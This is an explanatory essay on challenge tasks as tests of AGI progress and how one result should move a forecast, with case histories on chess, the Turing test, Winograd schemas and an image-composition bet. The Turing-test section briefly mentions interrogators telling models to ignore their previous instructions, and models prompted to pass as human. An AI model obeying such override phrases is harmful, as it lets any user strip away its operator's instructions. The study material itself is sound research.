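# Unsolved tasks as tests of progress toward general AI, and what one solved task should change in a forecast

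## What a challenge task is and how one result should move a forecast

A challenge task is one that no AI system can do when somebody publicly proposes it as a test of progress. For decades the standard example was beating the world chess champion. Later examples include drawing a picture that matches an awkward sentence and winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the strongest secondary-school mathematicians. People propose such tasks because they disagree about how close anyone is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. One side doubts that current methods lead to AGI and names something those methods can't do. The other side expects the gap to close, and sometimes bets money on it. When an AI system later does the task, both sides have to decide how much to change their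 forecasts.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper in which Mark Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain and can do nearly any work that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divided into ten equally weighted cognitive components. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

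The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family could not be applied without data on how much human labour the systems replace. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally carries little weight. But a bet on "AGI by 2030" has no clear meaning until the bettors agree on a definition.

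### Why people argue over single tasks

Even with a fixed definition, intelligence cannot be measured directly. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, calls it "invisible and intangible". Psychologists had this problem with traits such as personality long before computer scientists did, and they developed the idea of construct validity to deal with it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) have a poor record on construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts them with rulers and scales, which measure their object directly. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which relied on a contested definition of the ability being tested or had no definition.

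The usual solution is to replace the question with one that somebody can check, a step called operationalization. Alan Turing did this when he replaced "can machines think?" with a conversation game. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), early AI researchers had no agreed definition of intelligence, so they generally worked on particular capabilities instead, such as problem-solving and language use, and what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded. A single task with clear rules is the extreme case. Two people who agree about almost nothing else can agree on whether a machine won a chess match. They can still disagree about whether winning brings the machine closer to general intelligence, which needs a separate argument.

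### Who can already do the task

Some challenge tasks are easy for most people and hard for machines. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for puzzle-solving ability, and reports that humans can solve every game. A machine that fails such a task lacks something ordinary people have. A success removes that objection but shows little about how far the machine's ability extends.

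Other tasks, such as Olympiad problems, can be solved only by experts. A human medallist has almost certainly learned many simpler skills too, so the medal is good evidence of those as well. That inference doesn't hold for machines. Nguyen describes systems that solve research-level mathematics and still assert that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a pattern researchers call jagged intelligence. Burnell and colleagues recommend that any test of general ability include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, as well as tasks at the limit of human ability. Jaggedness is a good reason to include both.

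Some challenge tasks are open problems, which no person or machine is known to have solved, so a machine can't have memorised the answer. But there is also no answer key to check a solution against, and we learn almost nothing from a failure, because no human has succeeded either.

### The parts of a well-made challenge

A prediction about a task becomes a usable challenge once somebody writes down the task, the conditions, the judge, the deadline and the stakes. The written rules that decide the outcome are called the resolution criteria, and they matter most in borderline cases. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends stating before the final test which results would support a claim, which would defeat it and which would leave it unresolved. In his invented example, a law firm will accept AI-drafted memos if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% have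 a serious defect after a lawyer's review. Two of 200 memos have such a defect. That 1% rate looks like a pass, but the upper confidence bound is 3.11%, so under the firm's rule the question stays open.

Conditions cover time, cost and tools, and they can decide the result. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses (the software around a model during a test). The best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It was 99.9% with a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. A bet that "an AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have lost with the first harness and won with the second. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They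 concede that this is odd, like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Cost limits also vary widely. The standard-harness run cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries that must get through 120 tasks on $50 of computing.

The choice of judge matters least when a program can mark the answers. Nguyen contrasts such benchmarks with the Turing test, whose outcome depends heavily on subjective interpretation. When judging requires taste or expertise, as with a painting or a novel, the parties do best to name the judge in advance. They also need a deadline, because without one, no number of failures can disprove the claim that "machines will do this some day."

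Putting money or reputation at stake makes people careful about wording and draws effort toward the task. ARC Prize counted 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in its 2025 contest, though no one won the grand prize. That many people working on one kind of puzzle may well find a way to solve it that works for nothing else, and how much a solution should count depends on how likely that is.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

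Bayes' rule gives the size of an update, the change in a stated probability after new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

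likelihood ratio = (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (probability of the result if it is false)

Suppose the hypothesis is "AGI will exist by 2035", under some agreed definition, and a machine has just solved a challenge task. If that was twice as likely in a world where the hypothesis is true as in one where it is false, the likelihood ratio is 2. Someone who began at 10% multiplies odds of 1:9 by 2 to get 2:9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18%. Someone who began at 50% goes from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but they still disagree because they started with different probabilities.

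Evidence can multiply the odds of a claim many times and still leave it improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with real mortality figures. A randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000 had a 0.9% chance of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older multiplies the odds of death by about ten, but raises the chance only to 8.2%.

Some forecasters count evidence in bits, one bit for each doubling of the odds. In the example from LessWrong's *odds technical explanation*, a move from a probability of 1/3 to 4/5 takes the odds from 1:2 to 4:1, which is three doublings, or three bits. Few arguments about AI include such a number, although Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated an update in connection with a bet on the Mathematical Olympiad.

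The two probabilities in the ratio are hard to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with different starting opinions can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts a result if they know an objective probability or a frequency, or if the result follows logically from the hypothesis. A medical test, for example, has known error rates. A challenge task has no such rates, because nobody can compare how often computers win at chess in worlds with and without imminent AGI. The ratio for a challenge task is therefore a judgement, and most disputes after a task is solved are about the denominator, which is the probability that the task would have been solved even if AGI were not imminent.

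### A second route to success

In an invented example, broad progress toward general AI would give a task a 60% chance of being solved by the deadline. Without that progress, task-specific effort alone would give it a 6% chance. A solution would then have a likelihood ratio of 60/6, or 10, which is strong evidence of broad progress. If effort alone gave the task a 40% chance, perhaps because a prize had drawn a thousand teams, the ratio would fall to 60/40, or 1.5. The machine's performance could be identical in both cases. The table shows the consequences for someone who starts with a 10% probability that broad progress is happening.

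| Chance of a solution from effort alone | Likelihood ratio of a solution | Overall chance of a solution | Forecast after a solution | Forecast after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10 | 11.4% | 52.6% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 42% | 14.3% | 6.9% |

A second route can open in several ways. The most direct is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. Burnell and colleagues ask for private test sets because a system that has already seen the solutions, or strategies for the specific items, can score well without the ability being tested. Keeping items private is not enough, because plenty of practice on similar ones can have much the same effect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits this objection to François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark and argues that scores measure skill, which a system can gain from enough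 training data without any general reasoning. A system can also learn to rely on features that often accompany the right answer. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, apparently because they had learned to associate cows with pasture.

Reynolds doubts that adding tasks is enough by itself to rule out these routes. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have general capability, or it may depend on familiar formats, short tasks or overlap with its training data. These hypotheses all predict the same passes and differ only in what they predict for cases outside the tests. On his account, it helps to vary the suspected condition by changing the format, lengthening the task or using material from after the training date. In the table's terms, this means choosing a task on which effort alone would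 probably fail. How often success on one task goes with success on another is a separate empirical question.

### Why a failure has to count too

The last two columns of the table are linked because the possible forecasts, each weighted by the chance of reaching it, must average to the present forecast. In the first row, 11.4% of 52.6% plus 88.6% of 4.5% comes to 10%, the starting figure, and the second row gives the same total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes' Theorem* states the general rule that a hypothesis's present probability is the expectation of its probability once the results of an experiment are known.

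Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, begins *Conservation of Expected Evidence* with Friedrich Spee, a priest who complained in 1631 that witch-hunters took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof of cunning. Yudkowsky argues that if one outcome would raise a probability, the other has to lower it. So anyone who would think AGI nearer after an Olympiad gold must think it somewhat further off if the deadline passes without one. The same holds for a sceptic. If a machine's failure to compose images correctly is evidence that it doesn't understand language, then success is at least some evidence that it does, and the sceptic can't decide only after the success that the task never mattered.

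An expected result moves a forecast a little, and a surprising one moves it a lot. In the first row of the table, failure is far more likely than a solution, so failure lowers the forecast by about five points, while a solution raises it by more than 40. This is one reason bettors look for tasks on which their probabilities differ widely. If both sides are nearly sure that the machine will succeed, neither learns much when it does.

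### Necessary, sufficient, or merely evidence

People who propose a challenge task often don't make clear what they think a solution would show. They may see solving the task as necessary for AGI, so that a system that fails isn't AGI, or as sufficient, so that a system that succeeds is. Or they may see the result as evidence that changes the odds of AGI without settling the question.

The same arithmetic applies to all of these. A necessary condition is a result with probability 1 if the hypothesis is true. If an AGI were certain to succeed in the earlier invented case, where effort alone succeeds 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a success would be 1/0.4, or 2.5. A success would then raise a forecast of 10% to about 22%, and a failure would lower it to zero. So passing a necessary test supports the hypothesis, by an amount that depends entirely on how easily something less than AGI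 could pass. A sufficient condition is a result with probability 0 if the hypothesis is false. Nothing short of AGI could succeed, so one success would raise the forecast to 100%. It is hard to name a single task that plausibly meets this condition, since a system built or trained for any one task might solve it.

ARC Prize treats its own benchmark as closer to a necessary condition for AGI than a sufficient one. It says a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but at launch it said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It kept to this position after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, calling the result meaningful progress towards generalization. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly describes benchmarks in general as "probably necessary but insufficient evidence".

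A task can be called necessary for AGI only under a stated definition and stated conditions. Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness would have looked like a clear shortfall if nobody had tried the other harness. If a task is necessary, failing it shows that this system, tested in this way, is not AGI. A failure today is only ordinary evidence about whether AGI will exist by 2035, and its likelihood ratio for that hypothesis may well be close to 1.

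## Chess, conversation and ambiguous sentences as early tests of general intelligence

AI researchers call a task "AI-complete" if nothing short of general intelligence could do it. The name imitates "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a very large family, because mathematicians have proved how to translate each of those problems into it. Nobody has proved anything similar about chess or conversation, so the belief that such a task is AI-complete rests on intuition.

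### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that some programs might eventually beat anyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent, and as moody as people, rather than just chess programs. He imagined inviting one to play and getting the reply "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

Other people doubted that a machine could win at all. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, in 1978 the chess master David Levy won a ten-year bet that no computer would beat him. In 1984 a panel of experts still could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. In 1989 two machines from Carnegie Mellon University, Hitech and Deep Thought, beat two respected grandmasters, and IBM started work on the specialised chess computer that became Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov,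 in 1997.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by search, a method that would not help a machine talk about poetry. According to a magazine profile of Hofstadter quoted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), the machine worked through the opponent's possible replies to each legal move, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It scored the resulting positions with a fast formula and chose the move that led to the best score. It could score up to 330 million positions a second, or about 59 billion in three minutes, while Kasparov could weigh a few dozen.

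Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reread Hofstadter's passage while thinking about Deep Blue and called the prediction "thoroughly disproved". He added that it had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, unless hindsight was deceiving him. Hofstadter later responded "so what?" in an interview excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He said Deep Blue played very good chess but revealed nothing about how people play or how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

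That is a reasonable complaint about Deep Blue as psychology, but Hofstadter's 1979 prediction was still wrong, because it was about what else a winning program would be able to do. He had thought that a champion program with no other abilities could not exist, and IBM built one. Chess is an unusually clear case because everyone could see that the winner could only play chess. People therefore learned a lot about chess from the match, but very little about how close general intelligence was. Anyone who had shared the prediction also had a reason to be less confident about what the next task would require.

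### Conversation and the Kapor–Kurzweil wager

The conversation game that Turing proposed in 1950 looks like a better candidate, since the interrogator can ask about anything, including chess and poetry. The interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing suggested five minutes of conversation but left much else open, including how expert the interrogators should be.

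Loose rules for the Turing test make doubtful claims of success more likely. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman received credit for passing a Turing test in 2014. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of similar dubious claims.

In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made the first wager on Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stakes at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor doubted that a machine could impersonate a person through text without the body, emotions and lived experience that human conversation draws on. Kurzweil expected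 scientists to reverse-engineer the human brain and build programs that think like people, and he thought this research was accelerating. The systems that have come closest to winning him the bet learned from enormous amounts of text instead, so he may be right about the date even though he expected a different method.

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), the two bettors each sit on a three-person committee or send a delegate, and those two members choose the third. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at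 least two foils.

With only three judges, luck could affect the result. A computer with an independent 30% chance of fooling each judge would fool two or more in about 22% of trials. The rules require at least three trials in a session but set no minimum number that the computer must pass, so the committee may have to choose one.

### The experiment of 2025

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gave the first strong evidence of a pass, using a controlled version of Turing's three-party game. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human.

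The AI systems included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s used to check whether interrogators were paying attention. In some games, a short prompt told the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. In others, a "persona" prompt also told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The journal version, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a study with 205 more Prolific workers and 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place.

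The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2 | 75.5 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59.3 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45.4 | 64.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7 | 42.1 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26.4 | 47.1 | – |
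| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7 | 25.4 | – |
| ELIZA | 18.3 | 27.4 | 16.8 |

Across two studies using five-minute conversations, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They could tell ELIZA from a human, so they weren't just guessing at random.

It still falls well short of the wager's terms. The wager's two hours are eight times as long as even the extended conversations. The interrogators were students and paid volunteers, whereas the committee can pick judges who know how these systems fail. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the system to ignore its previous instructions. Few people did this, and 61% of games involved small talk. A prepared judge would probably do better,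 though nobody knows by how much. Interrogators in the third study still failed when given three times as long.

The wager runs to the end of 2029, and Kurzweil can win it only through a test held under its rules, so neither the 2025 paper nor its 2026 version settles it. The wager was still undecided in October 2025, when forecasters on the website Metaculus, answering Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the wager's test before 2030. In July 2025, traders on a smaller market, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, put Kurzweil's chances at 60%.

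### Ambiguous sentences

Long before this experiment, the trouble with judging conversations had persuaded the computer scientist Hector Levesque to look for a test with an answer key. He proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010, naming it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. The best-known pair of sentences is this:

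- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second to the suitcase. Readers work this out without noticing, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. The machine gets one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and has to say what "it" refers to.

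Pairing the sentences guarded against statistical tricks. Any clue outside the changed word points to the same noun in both sentences, so it must be wrong for one of them. A program that always picks the nearest noun will score 50% on average, the same as a coin toss. Levesque also ruled out pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away, leaving pairs that seemed to need common sense. He excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant, and a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in ordinary text.

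Machines did poorly on Winograd schemas for some years. Six systems entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems that the organisers had prepared as a preliminary round. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the original schemas was 57.1%, in 2018. Scores then rose very quickly. Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another group's reached 90.1% that November, compared with roughly 95% for people. Both systems were language models trained on huge collections of text and then on similar pronoun problems.

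Some suspected that the sentences still contained giveaways. Kocijan and colleagues cite an analysis that found them in 37 of 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired, which gives the answer away because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average only about 57%, so this flaw explains little of a 90% score. Elazar and colleagues later also blamed lenient scoring and knowledge leaking from the training data. When they corrected for these problems, the models' scores dropped significantly.

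Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped create the challenge, concluded that its designers had made the more basic mistake of assuming that a machine would have to use common sense, as people do, to work out what a pronoun refers to. A model trained on enough text could find other regularities that gave the right answer. The sentences also covered only part of common sense, with almost nothing about what one person believes another believes. Asking for explanations would have made the test more demanding, but the designers had no clear way to grade them.

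In February 2011 Hofstadter, whose chess prediction Davis had once called disproved, warned Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. The computer scientist Ed Hovy also warned that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

### Who moved the goalposts

Hofstadter's 1979 book also contains a joke that he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." People who expect AGI soon often make the same complaint seriously. They say that sceptics name a task that needs real intelligence, then decide it never did once a machine does it. The sceptics reply that the machine's success taught them that the task can be done without the ability it was meant to reveal.

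Both descriptions can fit the same event. It helps to ask whether anyone doubted the test before a machine passed it, and whether there is evidence, apart from disappointment, that the machine lacks the ability the test was meant to measure.

The evidence is overwhelming that winning at chess doesn't take general intelligence, as the sceptics say, because Deep Blue plainly could not do what Hofstadter had said a champion program would do. The complaint that sceptics changed their standard afterward is still partly fair to make against Hofstadter. He first said that winning would take general intelligence, then judged Deep Blue by how much it explained about human thought. Understanding human thought had always been his main interest, but it wasn't the standard in his prediction.

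The sceptics have a better case on the Winograd sentences. Their doubts were on record eight years before the high scores, and Elazar and colleagues tested their explanation. The challenge's creators did downgrade the task after systems solved it, but they admitted that they had expected more from it. After a talk about the challenge at a 2012 conference, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier had asked them whether success on this test alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. If they had answered publicly before 2019, the later argument would have been much shorter.

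Deep Blue's method was of little use for conversation, but the method that solved the Winograd sentences, training a large model on a great deal of text, also produced the systems in the 2025 Turing test. Kocijan and colleagues were right that a 90% score didn't demonstrate common sense. Their remark that such success might not even be progress towards it now looks too pessimistic, and the failures they listed came from much weaker models than today's. A forecaster in 2019 could have learned more from the method that solved the task than from the score.

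The Turing test is the hardest case. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport distinguishes three views. Some people take a pass as a sign of intelligence, some accept that a language model has passed but deny that it is intelligent, and others deny that any language model has passed. The experiment gives the doubters some support. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, and the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's overall success rate from 36% to 73% without teaching it any mathematics or science. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Bergen himself concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

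But nobody has shown that a narrow trick is enough to pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen point out that the machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes against, and ELIZA never came close. The models that passed can also do many other things that the test doesn't measure.

Whether a sceptic has moved the goalposts depends on what they had agreed to. In January 2026, The Batch's *New Year Special!* proposed replacing the Turing test with a Turing-AGI Test. Someone who accepted five minutes of chat as decisive in 2020 and now wants the new test has changed their standard and should say why. Kapor has not changed his, because he and Kurzweil agreed in writing in 2002 to two-hour interviews.

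## The bet on image composition, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet one of his readers $100 that within three years an AI system would be able to draw a set of difficult pictures correctly. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from written prompts. Its pictures usually contained the right things in the wrong arrangement. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, most of the shapes and colours appeared, but they weren't combined or placed as he had asked. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means working out the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they fit together. A system needs it to tell "astronaut rides horse" from "horse rides astronaut".

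Alexander had run into the problem while trying to design stained-glass windows. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of it, probably within months. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. He argued that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, said that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", and offered to bet.

### The terms

Alexander proposed the terms, which he reprints in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, he would choose the best image model then available, and he and Vitor would ask it for five pictures:

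- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox, with lipstick on the fox
- pixel art of a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral

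The model would make ten images for each prompt. It passed a prompt if at least one was correct "in every particular", and Alexander won if it passed three of the five. If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

These terms are better than those of most arguments about AI. But "correct in every particular" didn't specify how red a basketball has to be, and the rules didn't cover a model that would not generate images of people. Both problems came up within three months.

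### From none to five

DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. In September 2022 Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google did not let Imagen draw human figures, so robots replaced the people. Alexander later wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to this substitution. Vitor denied it in the blog's comments and said Alexander had declared the bet over without asking him.

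Many readers disputed the result, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data and rate AI output, had ten of its workers grade the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly on the best llama, partly because the "bell" looked like a globe, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. That left Alexander with one clear pass, and he withdrew his claim.

Surge AI repeated the exercise in January 2024 with two newer models. Midjourney failed on all 50 of its images. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 passed the cat and farmer prompts and came close on the fox. By December 2024, another version of Imagen had passed three of the five prompts, in Alexander's judgment. He couldn't reach Edwin Chen of Surge AI for a second opinion and waited for the deadline. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT 4o drew all five pictures correctly, each on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander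 had won, counting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

| Date | Model | Grader | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | – | pass | pass | – | pass | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | – | pass | – | – | – | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | – | pass | – | – | pass | 2 |
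| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | – | pass | pass | – | pass | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, Gwern | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 |

Vitor concluded that he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot". He pointed out that he would have won a two-year bet, and the gradings support this, since the best known score in the first half of 2024 was two. Alexander had expected a fix within months, but a clean one took three years. Neither man predicted the timing very well, but Vitor's stronger claim, that the problem was AI-complete, fares much worse. ChatGPT 4o was clearly not a general intelligence, so either it succeeded without solving the real problem or the problem was easier than he thought. Vitor took the first view, saying that the five examples had been a bit too easy and that models were still very far from truly solving the issue.

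### The choice of judge

Graders disagreed most where the terms were vaguest, and Alexander's own grading was inconsistent. He failed DALL-E 2 on the prompt for a farmer in a cathedral because the man stood in front of the building. He then passed Imagen on the same prompt for drawing a robot in a little hat, because he thought the ban on humans had made the task harder.

Alongside its ordinary ratings, Surge AI used a stricter test in which people described a picture without seeing the prompt. Nobody shown Imagen's fox mentioned lipstick. In 2024 two of DALL-E 3's fox pictures came close, and a lenient grader might have passed one of them, which would have given Alexander his third prompt. But people who saw the first picture without the prompt described a fox floating beside the astronaut, and one viewer of the other thought a cherry was coming out of the fox's mouth.

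In December 2022, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) opened with the condition that the win be "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Eighty-five people made forecasts, the community's probability was 90%, and the question resolved No. A play-money market on the same question was at 62% while traders waited for Chen's decision. One trader, who had sold at about 71% early in the year, gave "Always know your judge" as the reason in *2023 prediction evaluations*. The trader thought Chen had been right to reject Alexander's first claim, but noticed that Chen seemed to want pictures from which a person could reconstruct the prompt, when the terms only required pictures that matched it.

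A 90% forecast could therefore have been roughly right about image models but wrong about how strictly Edwin Chen would grade them. That "No" partly reflects his strictness, so it is an imperfect measure of how slowly AI moved in 2023. By June 2025 the choice of judge hardly mattered. A few commenters still said that the basketball was orange or that the stained glass was unconvincing, but they would have had to fail three of the five pictures to change the result.

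### What ten attempts are worth

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of claims made for neural networks, and compositionality is the weakness he has stressed most. He objected to the ten attempts in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (2022). "No junior high-school student ever has gotten ten tries", he wrote. Vitor also said that year that taking only the best image made the AI's job too easy.

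The size of the effect is easy to calculate if every image has the same chance of being right and the attempts are independent. A model that gets one image in ten right fails all ten attempts at a prompt with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. It therefore passes the prompt 65% of the time. To win the bet it needs at least three passes in five, and the chance of that is the sum of three terms:

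- exactly three passes: 10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² ≈ 34%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 31%
- all five: 0.65⁵ ≈ 12%

That comes to about 77%, so a model that is wrong nine times out of ten would probably win. With one attempt per prompt, the same model would win less than 1% of the time.

| Chance that one image is right | Passes a prompt in ten attempts | Wins with ten attempts | Wins with one attempt |
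|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

A limit on attempts also makes near misses look arbitrary. In 2022 Alexander also tried Google's PARTI, which passed two prompts and got a third right only in the eleventh image.

Real models don't behave quite like this table, because some prompts are far harder for them than others. In 2024, Surge AI reported that DALL-E 3 got nine images out of ten right for the prompt with a cat in a top hat, two out of ten for the one with a farmer, and none in 30 attempts at the other three. Overall, 11 of its 50 images were right, or 22%. If that rate had applied evenly to all five prompts, DALL-E 3 would have won more than 99% of the time, but it lost. The 30 failures were also unlikely to be bad luck, since a model with a one-in-ten chance on each image would miss all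 30 only about 4% of the time. More attempts at the failed prompts, such as the one with a bell on a llama's tail, would probably have helped little.

For the same reason, the final result is stronger evidence than a bare win would have been. ChatGPT 4o didn't need the ten attempts it was allowed. A model that was right only half the time on each prompt would produce five correct pictures in a row about 3% of the time. The images therefore make it unlikely that Alexander won because a mediocre model had many chances, which the win alone could not rule out.

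### Marcus's motte and bailey

Marcus accepted in 2025 that Alexander had won the bet, but objected to what Alexander concluded from it. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accused him of a "motte and bailey", which means proving a modest claim and then behaving as if a much bigger one had been established. Here the modest claim was that a model could draw some particular pictures, and the bigger one was that AI had mastered image compositionality, which is how Alexander's opening sentence described the bet.

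Marcus's first premise is that published test items lose their value. Public prompts can leak into the training data, and a company can pay people to produce examples of whatever the model is known to get wrong. Some readers raised the same worry with Alexander, who replied that he doubted anybody would bother to train a model specifically to pass his test. But Marcus had noted in 2022 that OpenAI's chief executive had called Alexander's earlier blog essential reading for people in the industry, so it is quite likely that someone at OpenAI had heard of the llama prompt.

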